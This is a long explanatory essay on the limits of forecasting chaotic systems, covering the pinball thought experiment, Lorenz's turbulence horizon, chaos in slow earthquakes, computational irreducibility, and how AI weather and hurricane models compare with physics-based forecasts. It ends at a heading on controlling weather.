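Imagine two possible paths that reach a disk a tiny distance apart. Because the disk is curved, the paths strike its surface at slightly different angles. The difference is at least the distance between the paths divided by R, and reflection doubles it. The paths then spread apart as they cross the gap, so at the next disk the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least

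2L/R = 2 × 5 / 2 = 5

An initial error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, over 12 bounces, reaching 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disk, so one path may hit the next disk while the other misses it. In the horizon formula, λ is ln 5 per bounce, so measuring ten times more precisely extends the forecast by ln 10 / ln 5, or about 1.4 bounces.

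| Initial error | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| Width of an atom | 11.9 |

Heninger argues that 12 bounces is the limit for any intelligence, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than an atom's width. That limit is too strict for such a heavy object. Under the principle, the more precisely we fix an object's position, the less precisely we can fix its velocity, but the effect shrinks as mass increases. If an 80-gram ball takes a tenth of a second to cross each gap, the best compromise between the two leaves an error of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. The extra precision adds only about ten bounces, for a total of 22.

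Heat usually limits the forecast sooner than quantum uncertainty does. At room temperature, thermal motion gives the ball a random speed of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second, which moves it by about a fifth of an atom's width during each crossing and limits the forecast to about 13 bounces. Cooling the table and pumping out the air could reduce the thermal error, but could not remove the quantum limit.

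Heninger's conclusion therefore still holds, although the limit on prediction is somewhat higher. It applies to a ball that nobody touches after launch, but not to one that is steered as it moves.

### Lorenz's finite horizon

According to the horizon formula, a forecast can reach any distance into the future if the measurements are precise enough. In 1969 Lorenz argued that this is not true of some fluids, which he described as "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems" (quoted in Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, 2026). In such a fluid, two nearly identical states become as different as two random ones within a fixed time, however small the initial difference. This is the butterfly effect in the strict sense, although popular accounts usually use the term for ordinary exponential growth of small differences.

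Lorenz's argument concerns turbulence, which consists of eddies of many sizes. Small eddies turn over faster than large ones. If a forecast starts with an error in only the small eddies, its prediction of them becomes completely wrong in roughly the time they take to turn over once. By then the error has spread to eddies twice as large, where the prediction takes somewhat longer to fail, and so on up to the largest.

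*Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024) gives Lorenz's rule for how long each step takes. Let k be the wavenumber of an eddy, which is inversely proportional to its size. If the energy at each wavenumber is proportional to k⁻ⁿ, the time an error takes to spread to eddies of the next size is

τ(k) ∝ k^((n − 3)/2)

In three-dimensional turbulence n is about 5/3, so the exponent is −2/3. Halving the size of the eddies doubles k, which multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the error takes a time T₀ to ruin the forecast of the largest eddies, the total time for an error that starts in infinitely small ones is

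T = T₀ (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = T₀ / (1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7 T₀

The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite total. The table shows how quickly it approaches that total.

| Size of the eddies where the error starts, relative to the largest | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| The same | 1.00 T₀ |
| 1/2 | 1.63 T₀ |
| 1/8 | 2.28 T₀ |
| About 1/1,000 | 2.69 T₀ |
| About 1/1,000,000 | 2.70 T₀ |

If a forecaster already measures every eddy down to a thousandth of the largest one's size, measuring a thousand times more finely extends the forecast by less than 2% of T₀. On the pinball table, a thousandfold gain in precision adds 4.3 bounces to the forecast, however precise the measurements already are.

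The result depends on n. If n were 3, every step would take the same time, so each halving of the smallest measured size would add another T₀. The largest weather systems are closer to this case than small-scale turbulence is.

The argument also assumes eddies of every size down to zero. In a real fluid, viscosity smooths out the smallest ones, and below that scale errors grow exponentially again. In principle, forecasters could then extend the horizon by measuring more precisely. Valadão and colleagues explain why this is useless in practice, using the example of a wind of 10 metres per second with eddies up to a kilometre across. Their formulas imply that the largest eddies turn over in about 100 seconds, the smallest are about 0.2 millimetres across, and the tiniest errors grow 2.7-fold every 3 milliseconds. To forecast another 100 seconds ahead, forecasters would have to reduce the initial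 error by a factor of about 10¹³⁷⁰⁰.

The random motion of molecules makes that impossible. It gives a parcel of air 0.2 millimetres across a random speed about 1/2,000 that of the smallest eddies, and errors grow 2,000-fold in about 25 milliseconds. Measuring the air down to its thermal noise, rather than just down to the smallest eddies, would therefore extend a forecast by only a few hundredths of a second.

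Valadão and colleagues tested the effect of thermal noise in a shell model, a simplified simulation of turbulence that keeps the range of eddy sizes but leaves out the eddies' positions. They started two copies of the model from exactly the same state and gave them different random noise. The copies separated, and the differences between them soon grew at the same rates as in a model without noise.

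Lorenz's argument is an estimate from typical speeds and sizes, and nobody has derived it rigorously from the equations of a real fluid. But simulations of three-dimensional turbulence support the growth rates it assumes. Mathematicians have proved a related result for the Kraichnan model, an idealised fluid with a random velocity field. Two particles that start at the same point can drift apart, even in the limit where the noise acting on them vanishes.

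A simple equation illustrates how this can happen. In turbulence, the speed at which two nearby particles separate is roughly proportional to the cube root of the distance r between them. In suitable units,

dr/dt = r^(1/3)

If r starts at exactly zero, one solution of the equation is that r stays at zero forever. Another is r = (2t/3)^(3/2), in which the particles separate immediately. The exact law and the exact starting point therefore do not determine what happens next, so even Laplace's intelligence could not predict it. In a real fluid, viscosity removes this ambiguity by smoothing the flow at very short distances.

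*Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* connects the question of whether the full equations of fluid flow have a finite forecast horizon to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize problems. If the solutions for a viscous fluid always remain smooth, the horizon is not finite in the strictest sense, because a small enough initial error always extends the forecast. That would make no difference to any physical forecaster, as the example of the wind shows.

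### Chaos in slow earthquakes

To apply the horizon formula to a fault, researchers have to estimate how fast forecast errors grow, which requires data on many cycles. Slow slips like those in Cascadia are the best natural source of such data because they repeat often. *The predictable chaos of slow earthquakes* (Gualandi, Avouac and colleagues, 2020) analyses ten years of slip on 13 segments of the Cascadia plate boundary. One of its methods was to find different times when a segment was in nearly the same state and measure how quickly its later behaviour diverged. The paper estimates horizons from a few days to about two months.

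Gualandi and colleagues tested for chaos by comparing the record from each of the 13 segments with artificial records that had similar fluctuations but no deterministic pattern. The evidence for chaos was clear in only two segments, both in the north, where the data were least noisy. The results were ambiguous for three others, and the remaining eight looked no different from random noise. Even the two clear segments looked random until the researchers filtered the data. The filter delayed the signal by 115 days, longer than the horizon, so the method could not have given a warning in time.

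Estimated horizons for slow slip, such as two months, are roughly the time in which an error grows 2.7-fold. By the horizon formula, a forecast can reach about seven times that long if its initial error is 1,000 times smaller than the tolerable error. Better instruments might therefore extend slow-slip forecasts well beyond two months.

Truttmann, Poulet and colleagues (2024), in *Slow slip events in New Zealand*, also found evidence of chaos at New Zealand's Hikurangi plate boundary and suggested that forecasts a few weeks ahead might be possible. Keane, Poulet and Veveakis (2026), in *Is Seismic Forecasting Possible with Physics-based AI?*, fitted the GPS records with a physical model in which heat releases water from minerals in the fault and the rising water pressure lets the fault slip. They estimated a forecast horizon of 37.9 days, about double what they obtained without their method.

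They then used the fitted records to forecast a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in 2024 from 100 different starting dates. The forecast date was on average six days too early. The result is promising, but it concerns a single earthquake that had already happened, at stations chosen because the model fitted them best. The horizon is also doubtful, because Keane and colleagues calculated it from the fitted curves, which came from a deterministic model and would look fairly predictable even if the fault were not. In the same year, Poulet, Truttmann and colleagues still considered the observations too short and noisy for reliable forecasting.

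The outlook for ordinary earthquakes is much worse. In Cascadia, the forecast horizon was a fraction of the duration of a large slow slip. If the same proportion holds for earthquakes above magnitude 6, which last about 10 to 100 seconds, their horizon would be seconds. Jean-Philippe Avouac, a geophysicist who worked on the study, suggests "a few seconds" in Caltech's *Slow Earthquakes in Cascadia are Predictable*, but adds that nobody knows yet.

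If errors on a fault always grew 2.7-fold every ten seconds, a forecast one day ahead would require an initial error about 10³⁷⁵⁰ times smaller than the tolerable one, which is physically impossible. But errors probably grow much more slowly during the decades when the fault is stuck. A horizon of seconds may therefore apply mainly to how a rupture develops once it has begun, and be a poor guide to how far ahead someone could forecast its start.

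In *Scaled seismotectonic models of megathrust seismic cycles*, Corbi, Gualandi and colleagues (2025) found some evidence for this difference. They built small gel and foam models of a subduction zone and filmed between 34 and 67 slips in each experiment. One method gave a horizon of about 2 to 5 video frames during slips and 16 to 27 frames between them. In the gel model, one measurement also dropped clearly before a slip. They saw no such drop in the foam model, perhaps because the camera was too slow to record it.

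Corbi and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that chaotic faults have few enough variables to be fairly easy to model. Their models, like the slow slips in Cascadia, seemed to need fewer than five variables on average. But when researchers applied the same analysis to a simulation with several thousand variables, it again gave an average below five, so the low number may result partly from having too little data.

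### Small disturbances that friction amplifies

Small random fluctuations in stress, more than chaos, may explain why earthquakes come at irregular intervals. *Stochastic Chaos and Predictability in Laboratory Earthquakes* (Gualandi, Faranda and colleagues, 2022) analysed 14 experiments in which a machine pushed steadily on layers of quartz powder until they slipped. The equations of friction gave perfectly regular slips under these conditions, but the real slips were slightly irregular. The researchers reproduced the irregularity by adding random fluctuations of less than 1% to the modelled stress. Friction amplified these fluctuations, and small errors grew 2.7-fold in under a second. Repeating an experiment would therefore give about the same average and spread of intervals, but a different sequence of slips.

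Tides, groundwater, air pressure and other earthquakes can also disturb natural faults, changing the stress on them by 10 to 100 kilopascals. At a depth of 10 kilometres, that is at most about 0.04% of the pressure from the overlying rock, which is roughly 265,000 kilopascals. Gualandi, Faranda and colleagues, in *Deterministic and stochastic chaos characterize laboratory earthquakes* (2023), estimate that fluctuations of up to about 150 kilopascals would make the intervals between earthquakes vary by a few percent. A 3% variation would be six years for a fault that breaks every 200 years.

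A superintelligence could calculate the tides centuries ahead and measure most of the other disturbances as they happened. But it could not know decades in advance how much rain would fall on a fault, because weather has its own forecast horizon. The date of an earthquake decades away would therefore remain somewhat uncertain even if the fault behaved quite regularly.

This uncertainty is small compared with the variation seismologists observe. At Parkfield, a typical interval between earthquakes differed from the average by about a third. If the laboratory estimate applies there, outside disturbances explain only a small part of this variation. The rest could come from chaos, or from differences in stress and friction that better measurements would reveal.

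### The cost of simulation

Someone who knew the exact state of a fault would still have to calculate what happens next. This takes a lot of computation because a fault hardly moves for centuries and then changes within fractions of a second. In *Machine-learned acceleration of earthquake sequence simulations*, Yanagi, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated 20,000 years of earthquakes on a fault simplified to a line, which took 84 hours on a computer running 16 processes at once. Each earthquake took about 88 seconds to calculate. Together, the earthquakes took around 68 of the 84 hours, although they occupied a tiny fraction of the simulated time.

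Yanagi and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated earthquakes to calculate a fault's state after a rupture directly from its state before. The network took about 0.02 seconds per earthquake, and the whole simulation took 11.1 hours, 7.6 times faster than without the network. On a more varied fault, the network made the simulation 12.2 times faster.

The network's estimates of how stress changed in an earthquake were typically off by 7% to 13%. Chaos would amplify such errors, so the faster simulation could not match the full simulation's sequence of individual earthquakes for long. It reproduced the overall distributions of magnitudes and intervals fairly well, but rare combinations less accurately. On the simpler fault, a large earthquake directly followed another large one 2.5% of the time in the faster simulation, compared with 0.2% in the full one.

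A realistic simulation would take far more computation. Halving the distance between points in a three-dimensional grid gives eight times as many points and usually requires time steps half as long, so the calculation takes about 16 times as much computation. For the wind in Lorenz's argument, a grid fine enough to include the smallest eddies would need about 2 × 10²⁰ points per cubic kilometre of air. Simulating that many points would be a serious obstacle for any real AI. Even a superintelligence with arbitrarily large computing power would lack the measurements to fill the grid.

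### Systems with no shortcut

For some systems, a formula gives the future state without calculating the steps in between. Astronomers can work out where a planet orbiting a single star will be in 1,000 years without following it day by day. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many systems allow no such shortcut, and that the only way to find their future state is to simulate every step. He called this computational irreducibility.

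Wolfram's examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. In one, rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. This rule does have a shortcut. A cell will be black after 1,024 steps if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black in the starting row.

Rule 110 looks hardly more complicated, but Matthew Cook proved that it can carry out any computation that a computer can. A comparable shortcut for rule 110 would therefore make it possible to skip ahead in every computation, which computer scientists have proved impossible. This result applies to an idealised system. Wolfram's broader claim that most complex natural systems are irreducible is a conjecture that nobody has proved for faults or the atmosphere.

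Even a proof that faults are computationally irreducible would rule out only a shortcut to the exact result, and earthquake forecasters don't need to know what every grain of rock will do. In 2004 Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld grouped the cells of several automata into larger blocks and looked for rules that governed the blocks. They found that the large-scale behaviour of an irreducible automaton can be predictable, even for at least one automaton capable of any computation.

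In 1999 Cristopher Moore and Martin Nilsson proved that predicting a sandpile in three or more dimensions is P-complete. An ordinary computer can solve such a problem in a reasonable time by working step by step, but most theorists believe that dividing the work among a huge number of processors cannot make it dramatically faster. For one-dimensional piles, Moore and Nilsson found a fast method that does divide the work this way. The original two-dimensional model was still an open problem when the survey *How hard is it to predict sandpiles on lattices?* appeared in 2019.

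None of these results would stop a superintelligence from predicting an avalanche. A computer can simulate the topplings much faster than real sand falls, so it can finish first without a shortcut. The results matter more for very large systems, which take an enormous number of steps to simulate.

Some questions have no general method of solution, however much time and computing power are available. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. In 1990 Moore showed that a particle moving in three dimensions under suitable forces can imitate any computer program. So no method can always determine whether such a particle will ever enter a given region, even from its exact starting position. Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda and colleagues constructed a similar example in 2021 for an idealised fluid without viscosity.

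These theorems have very little bearing on practical forecasts. They concern an unlimited future, whereas a 30-year forecast requires simulating only 30 years. A system also usually needs exact values to imitate a computer. Moore's particle, for instance, stores its program in the endless digits of its position, and the slightest noise would erase most of them. In 2012 Mark Braverman, Alexander Grigo and Cristóbal Rojas proved that, in a broad class of systems, even a little noise destroys the ability to imitate arbitrary programs. They also showed that noise makes it possible to compute the long-run statistics of such systems efficiently.

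### What stays predictable

Chaos usually leaves averages and distributions intact. A standard example is a number x between 0 and 1 that changes at each step according to the rule

x → 4x(1 − x)

Small errors in x double at each step on average. Someone who knows the starting value to ten decimal places loses all useful information about x after about 33 steps. But for almost every starting value, x spends about 20% of its time below 0.1, and its long-run average is 0.5. A forecaster can predict these figures a million steps ahead without measuring x.

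Yanagi and colleagues checked whether the same was true of their simulated fault by comparing one simulation of 6,000 earthquakes with 150 simulations of 40 earthquakes each, which started from different random states. The distributions of magnitudes and of intervals between earthquakes were nearly identical. A superintelligence that knew the right laws of friction and the properties of a fault could therefore calculate how often it produces large earthquakes without knowing the fault's present state. On a real fault, seismologists have to estimate these distributions from a handful of earthquakes.

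Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaos in which even a system's statistics are unpredictable. In non-stationary chaos, the averages change unpredictably over time. In multistable chaos, a system can settle into one of several kinds of behaviour with different averages, and a tiny difference at the start may determine which. A superintelligence could still find some patterns, such as how energy is distributed among the eddies of a fluid, but it could not recover all the information that chaos had destroyed.

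Some faults may have a similar problem. In the laboratory, small disturbances can switch a fault near the boundary between stable and unstable sliding from fast slips to a mixture of fast and slow ones. Slow slips release stress without strong shaking. If a natural fault behaved this way, small changes in stress could alter how often damaging earthquakes occur, and even a very long record might give the wrong rate for the next century.

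## Weather, where learning systems passed expected limits

In the twentieth century, meteorologists came to believe that nobody could forecast a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead. One estimate put the data needed to learn forecasting from past records alone, without the equations of physics, at about 10³⁰ years. AI models now forecast very well after training on about 40 years of data, so the estimate was far too high. There is also evidence against the two-week limit, but it is weaker.

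### Where the two-week limit came from

Lorenz's argument about turbulence gave meteorologists a reason to expect a limit to how far ahead weather can be forecast, but the two-week figure is older. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues found that small errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the global atmosphere. At that rate, an error grows sevenfold in two weeks. Lorenz's 1969 model was poorly suited to estimating the limit, as he later acknowledged, because it left out friction and the temperature contrasts that feed large storms.

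Later estimates are mostly somewhat longer, and they depend on the method.

| What researchers estimated | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| Error growth in the 1966 model | About 14 days |
| Physics-based forecasts of 2019, if their initial error were ten times smaller | About 15 days in the mid-latitudes |
| Divergence of nearly identical runs of a model detailed enough to simulate storm clouds | 17 days in the mid-latitudes, more than 20 in the tropics |
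| The average of many forecasts from slightly different starting states | About 23 days |

These figures all come from physics-based models, and none is a proof. They also concern the weather on particular days. Slower changes, especially in the ocean, can be predicted further ahead. NOAA predicted 2026's very strong El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, months in advance, according to its *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

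### Why 40 years of records were enough

The estimate of 10³⁰ years assumed a very simple way of learning from data. The forecaster looks for a past day when the weather over a large part of the world nearly matched today's, and predicts that the same weather will follow. Good matches are extremely rare because the weather has to agree in many places at once. If 33 independent numbers were enough to describe the atmosphere, and each had a one in ten chance of matching on any past day, all 33 would match about once in 10³³ days, or 3 × 10³⁰ years.

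AI weather models don't search for matching days. As Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, explain, they learn a function that turns the present state of the atmosphere into its state a little later:

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

Here x(t) is the wind, temperature, humidity and other weather variables at every point of a global grid, N is a neural network, and Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. To forecast ten days ahead in six-hour steps, the model runs 40 times, using each result as the starting point for the next step.

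Google DeepMind's GraphCast was trained on weather from 1979 to 2015, about 54,000 six-hour steps. In the small version of the model, whose grid points are about 111 kilometres apart at the equator, each state consists of roughly five million numbers. A function learned from these examples can give a good forecast for a state that has never occurred before. Air also obeys the same laws everywhere, so the network can learn something about Pacific storms from Atlantic ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite evidence that AI models transfer what they learn between regions.

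The estimate of 10³⁰ years therefore applied to only one method, but people mistook it for a limit on all learning from data. Such estimates are a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do, because it might find a method nobody has considered.

However, most AI weather models learned from ERA5 rather than from raw measurements. ERA5 is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model to fill the gaps between instruments. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI models generally get their starting states from physics-based models too. Some newer systems forecast directly from observations, but even these use data products that rely on physical modelling.

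### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Hurricanes are among the hardest tests for weather models. Large-scale winds steer a hurricane, while its strength depends on small-scale processes near its core, so forecasters have traditionally used separate models for track and strength. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a single model that predicts both. The model, which the company and its partners presented in *Nature* in August 2026, learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms.

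The model showed its one-day lead over earlier models in tests on storms from 2023 and 2024. Three days ahead, it typically missed a storm's position by about 100 kilometres and its wind speed by about 11 knots, or 20 kilometres an hour. Google DeepMind estimates that the one-day improvement would have taken a decade at the previous rate of progress. A 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips, so it is practical to generate 1,000 scenarios for each storm. The model uses a coarse 28-kilometre grid, and a smaller version with a 111-kilometre grid also does well. Its developers do not fully understand why such coarse data are enough.

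The official results for the model's first season are more modest. Every year, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) assesses its own forecasts and the models it uses. In the assessment for 2025, *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found that Google DeepMind's model slightly beat the official Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead, but not at four or five days. In the eastern Pacific, it did especially well from two to five days ahead. However, the NHC had already begun using the model in its official forecasts that year, according to Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, so the two sets of forecasts were not fully independent.

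The model's lead grew in 2026. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026) reports results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The model's five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts. Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as accurate as the official ones. The most accurate strength forecasts came from HCCA, a method that combines several models and corrects their biases.

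Learning systems had another success with Hurricane Isaias, which hit Destin, Florida, on 9 October. The main European and American physics-based systems predicted landfall farther west and at least a day later than it happened. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's models predicted the time to within a few hours three days ahead, and came closest to the right place. But Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, so most of the season's evidence comes from the Pacific, which had a record number of storms.

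Even the best models' forecasts can still change abruptly. Dan Brown of the NHC says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" their projections from one run to the next. During Hurricane Lowell, which affected Hawaii in September, Google DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast but jumped around far more at first. Such shifts matter to officials deciding whether to evacuate a coast, because they can't reverse that decision every six hours.

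All these improvements lie well inside the two-week limit. They show that forecasts for the first few days had plenty of room to improve, but they do not test how far ahead anyone could forecast in principle.

### Starting states found with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit more directly, by looking for the starting state that would give GraphCast its best possible forecast. They began with the ERA5 state for a given moment, ran the forecast and compared it with the real weather at every six-hour step. They then calculated how a small change in each starting value would affect the total error, and adjusted all the values slightly in the direction that reduced it:

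x(new) = x(old) − η ∂L/∂x

L is the error over the whole forecast, and η sets the size of the adjustment. They repeated the adjustment many times, first fitting the first two days and then adding three days at a time until the forecast covered two weeks.

The experiment covered 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, a year that GraphCast had not trained on. Ten days ahead, the squared error was on average 86% lower than in forecasts from the unadjusted states, and at least 77% lower in every case. The average reduction means that the typical size of the errors fell by about 63%.

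For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim extended the fit to 32 days. These forecasts were about as accurate after 15 days as ordinary ones after five. They still had statistically significant skill at predicting large-scale pressure patterns after 33 days. Their correlation with the real departures from average conditions stayed above 0.6, the usual threshold for a useful forecast, for 27.5 days.

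Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim needed the weather of the following weeks to find a good starting state for 1 January. In a chaotic system, later weather contains information about the starting state that no instrument could have recorded. Small differences in GraphCast eventually double about once a day, which would make them about 1,000 times larger after ten days. Someone who knows the weather on the tenth day can therefore rule out starting states that looked identical to the right one on the first day. Longer forecasts needed finer adjustments to the starting state, and Vonich and Hakim could fit more than 14 days only by calculating with more digits.

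Forecasters could use a small part of the correction in advance. On average, the adjustments strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather balloon measurements also suggest that part of this circulation is too weak in ERA5, so the average adjustment probably corrects a real error. But when Vonich and Hakim added only this average to every starting state, the forecast error fell by 1% to 2%. Most of the benefit came from adjustments specific to each day, which changed substantially within a day or two.

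The adjustments also helped a different model much less. Vonich and Hakim gave the same 732 starting states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model from the Chinese company Huawei. Four days ahead, its squared error fell by 21% on average, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. Part of the gap is due to technical differences. Pangu-Weather starts from one state, while GraphCast uses two states six hours apart, and Pangu-Weather leaves out some of the adjusted variables. But many of the adjustments probably compensated for GraphCast's mistakes. In an earlier study of a single heatwave, Vonich and Hakim had found similar improvements in both models, but the larger sample did not show this.

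Vonich and Hakim think the most natural explanation for their results is that the large-scale atmosphere is predictable for at least 30 days. Their results don't establish this, because a chaotic model can have a starting state that fits even a completely unpredictable series. For example, under the chaotic rule x → 4x(1 − x), any series of 30 coin tosses has a starting value of x whose path falls in the lower half of the range at every head and in the upper half at every tail. Nobody could find this value before the tosses, and it doesn't help predict the 31st.

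GraphCast has much less freedom than this, because two starting states had to reproduce 128 later ones. The forecasts that Vonich and Hakim fitted to only 14 days also stayed better than ordinary ones until nearly day 30, so the fit had captured more than a list of past events. But the fitted forecasts were still close to the real weather on day 14, and any forecast that close would do well for some time afterwards. Their later accuracy doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the weather of day 14 from what was observable on day 0.

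### The missing butterfly effect

Another reason to be careful about using AI models to measure the atmosphere's predictability limit is that some lack the butterfly effect in the strict sense, in which the smallest disturbances grow fastest at first. Physics-based models show this effect. When Tobias Selz and George Craig tested Pangu-Weather with smaller and smaller disturbances in 2023, small and large ones grew at about the same exponential rate, so the model was chaotic but lacked the effect. Selz and Craig found the same in several other AI models in 2026.

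Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the training data. ERA5 comes from a model with a grid of about 31 kilometres, which is too coarse to show individual storm clouds, and the AI models usually advance in steps of at least six hours. The networks therefore don't learn the small, fast processes in which errors grow most quickly.

They tested this explanation on Lorenz 96, a simplified model of the atmosphere with eight slow variables for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones for small-scale processes. They trained networks of identical design on data that varied in completeness. Like AI weather models, the networks that received only the slow variables at long intervals made accurate forecasts and showed no strict butterfly effect. In networks that received every variable at every time step, errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the full equations, but forecasts of the slow variables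 were about seven times worse. The Lyapunov exponent of the slow variables, which measures how fast small errors grow, was about eight times smaller in the network with the sparsest data than in the true system.

A neural network can forecast weather better when it is trained on coarser data. It learns how small-scale processes affect the large scales on average, without having to represent the processes themselves. A model that represents small-scale details will get many of them wrong, and these errors spread to the large scales. Physics-based models still generally improve with finer grids, because they need fewer rough approximations of small-scale processes.

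Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. It has four networks, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one separately and found that the 24-hour network kept useful skill for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the 1-hour network. Small disturbances also grew faster in the 1-hour network, first at small scales and then at larger ones.

This is weaker evidence than the Lorenz 96 experiment. To forecast two days ahead, the 1-hour network takes 48 steps where the 24-hour network takes two, so its errors have more chances to build up. It also produces more variation at the smallest scales than ERA5 contains, so some of the growth is probably unrealistic. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not call this growth the real butterfly effect, because even hourly ERA5 data leave out most small-scale processes.

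Researchers also trained networks to run the weather backwards. On ERA5 data, one such network could reconstruct the weather with useful skill up to 6.5 days into the past, while its forward counterpart could forecast 9.1 days ahead. Physics-based equations quickly break down in reverse, because friction and other losses become gains and tiny errors grow very fast. The AI models have evidently learned a smoother and more reversible atmosphere than the real one.

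Slow error growth in an AI model is no evidence that errors grow slowly in the real atmosphere, because real storm clouds affect the weather whether or not a model represents them. If their effects spread to larger scales as Lorenz described, the weather will eventually depart from any forecast that does not include them. An AI model can avoid adding mistakes about storm clouds, but it cannot remove the uncertainty the clouds create.

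Physics-based models don't settle the matter either, because they have known flaws of their own. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn against treating every disagreement with these models as an error in the AI. A prospective test would be more convincing. If its single forecasts regularly matched the weather on individual days more than three weeks later, the two-week limit would clearly be wrong. A superintelligence could extract more from existing satellite data and design better instruments, which would bring its forecasts closer to the atmosphere's limit, but nobody yet knows exactly where that limit is.

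### Weather without precedent

AI models are least reliable for some of the most dangerous weather. Beucler and colleagues warn that these models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes absent from their training data. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a comparison published in *Science Advances* in 2026. The equations of physics still apply to a heatwave hotter than any on record, but a neural network has to extrapolate from what it has learned.

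An AI model may forecast an event that is unprecedented in one place by learning from similar events elsewhere. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues studied AI forecasts of the 2024 rainfall in Dubai, unprecedented for the city, as an example of this transfer between regions. Such transfer can't help when the training data contains nothing similar from any region.

Networks are usually trained to minimise squared error, which also makes their forecasts too mild. Suppose a storm of strength 1 is equally likely to hit either of two towns. A forecast of strength 1 at the first town and 0 at the second has a squared error of 0 if right and 2 if wrong, or 1 on average. A forecast of 0.5 at both towns always has an error of 0.5. Training therefore favours forecasting a weak storm in both towns, even though the storm always hits just one of them at full strength. Models that generate many separate scenarios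 can avoid this problem by putting a strong storm in one town in half of the scenarios and in the other town in the rest.

ERA5 also underestimates the strength of tropical cyclones, and models trained on it tend to do the same. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a persistent weakness. According to Lowry, the European AI model's forecasts of hurricane strength in 2025 were worse than long-run averages. A correction introduced in August 2026 cut the model's errors to about a third when its developers applied it to the 2025 storms after the fact. Google DeepMind probably avoided much of this problem by training on historical storm records as well as atmospheric data.

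A superintelligence could use a fast neural network for ordinary weather and detailed physical simulations for conditions outside the historical record. The simulations require knowing the governing equations, and one of the main differences between weather and earthquakes is that we know them for weather.

### What weather forecasters have and seismologists lack

Meteorologists find out very quickly whether they were right. While a tropical cyclone is active, the NHC issues a forecast every six hours for eight times between 12 hours and five days ahead. After the season, it compares each with the best estimate of where the storm was and how strong it was. The skill score for track forecasts is

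s = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b

where e_f is the error of the forecast and e_b is the error of a simple baseline that uses only a storm's recent behaviour and the behaviour of past storms. In 2025 the official Atlantic forecasts had a skill of 72% two days ahead.

The NHC issued 240 Atlantic forecasts that year, well below average. They covered only 13 storms, so they are far from independent, but forecasters everywhere can also test their models on ordinary weather every day. By comparison, the decade-long Californian test of earthquake forecasts included very few large earthquakes. Errors in Atlantic track forecasts made one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades, mostly before AI models came into use.

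The atmosphere is also much easier to observe than a fault. Satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations measure it continually, and physics-based models turn these measurements into a complete map every few hours. Despite its errors, the map is accurate enough to start a forecast that stays useful for more than a week. No comparable map exists of the stress and friction on a fault, so a neural network has no record from which to learn how they change from day to day.

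Meteorologists could fill many gaps in their observations because they already knew the equations of fluid motion and heat. Seismologists know the basic laws of mechanics, but they don't know exactly how friction behaves on a natural fault during a large earthquake, or how it varies from place to place. Training an earthquake model on a catalogue of past earthquakes is a little like training a weather model on a list of hurricane landfalls, with no measurements of wind or pressure in between. A superintelligence might work out the missing laws of friction from laboratory experiments and existing recordings, but it would also need far more measurements from deep underground to reconstruct the state of faults as ERA5 does for the atmosphere.

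## Controlling a system instead of forecasting it

Someone who can act on a chaotic system may not need to forecast it far ahead. A person balancing a broom on one hand doesn't know which way it will lean in ten seconds, but can keep it upright by correcting each lean as it starts. A superintelligence might control storms and faults in the same way, a possibility also raised in debates about AI risk.

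### Von Neumann's plan for the weather

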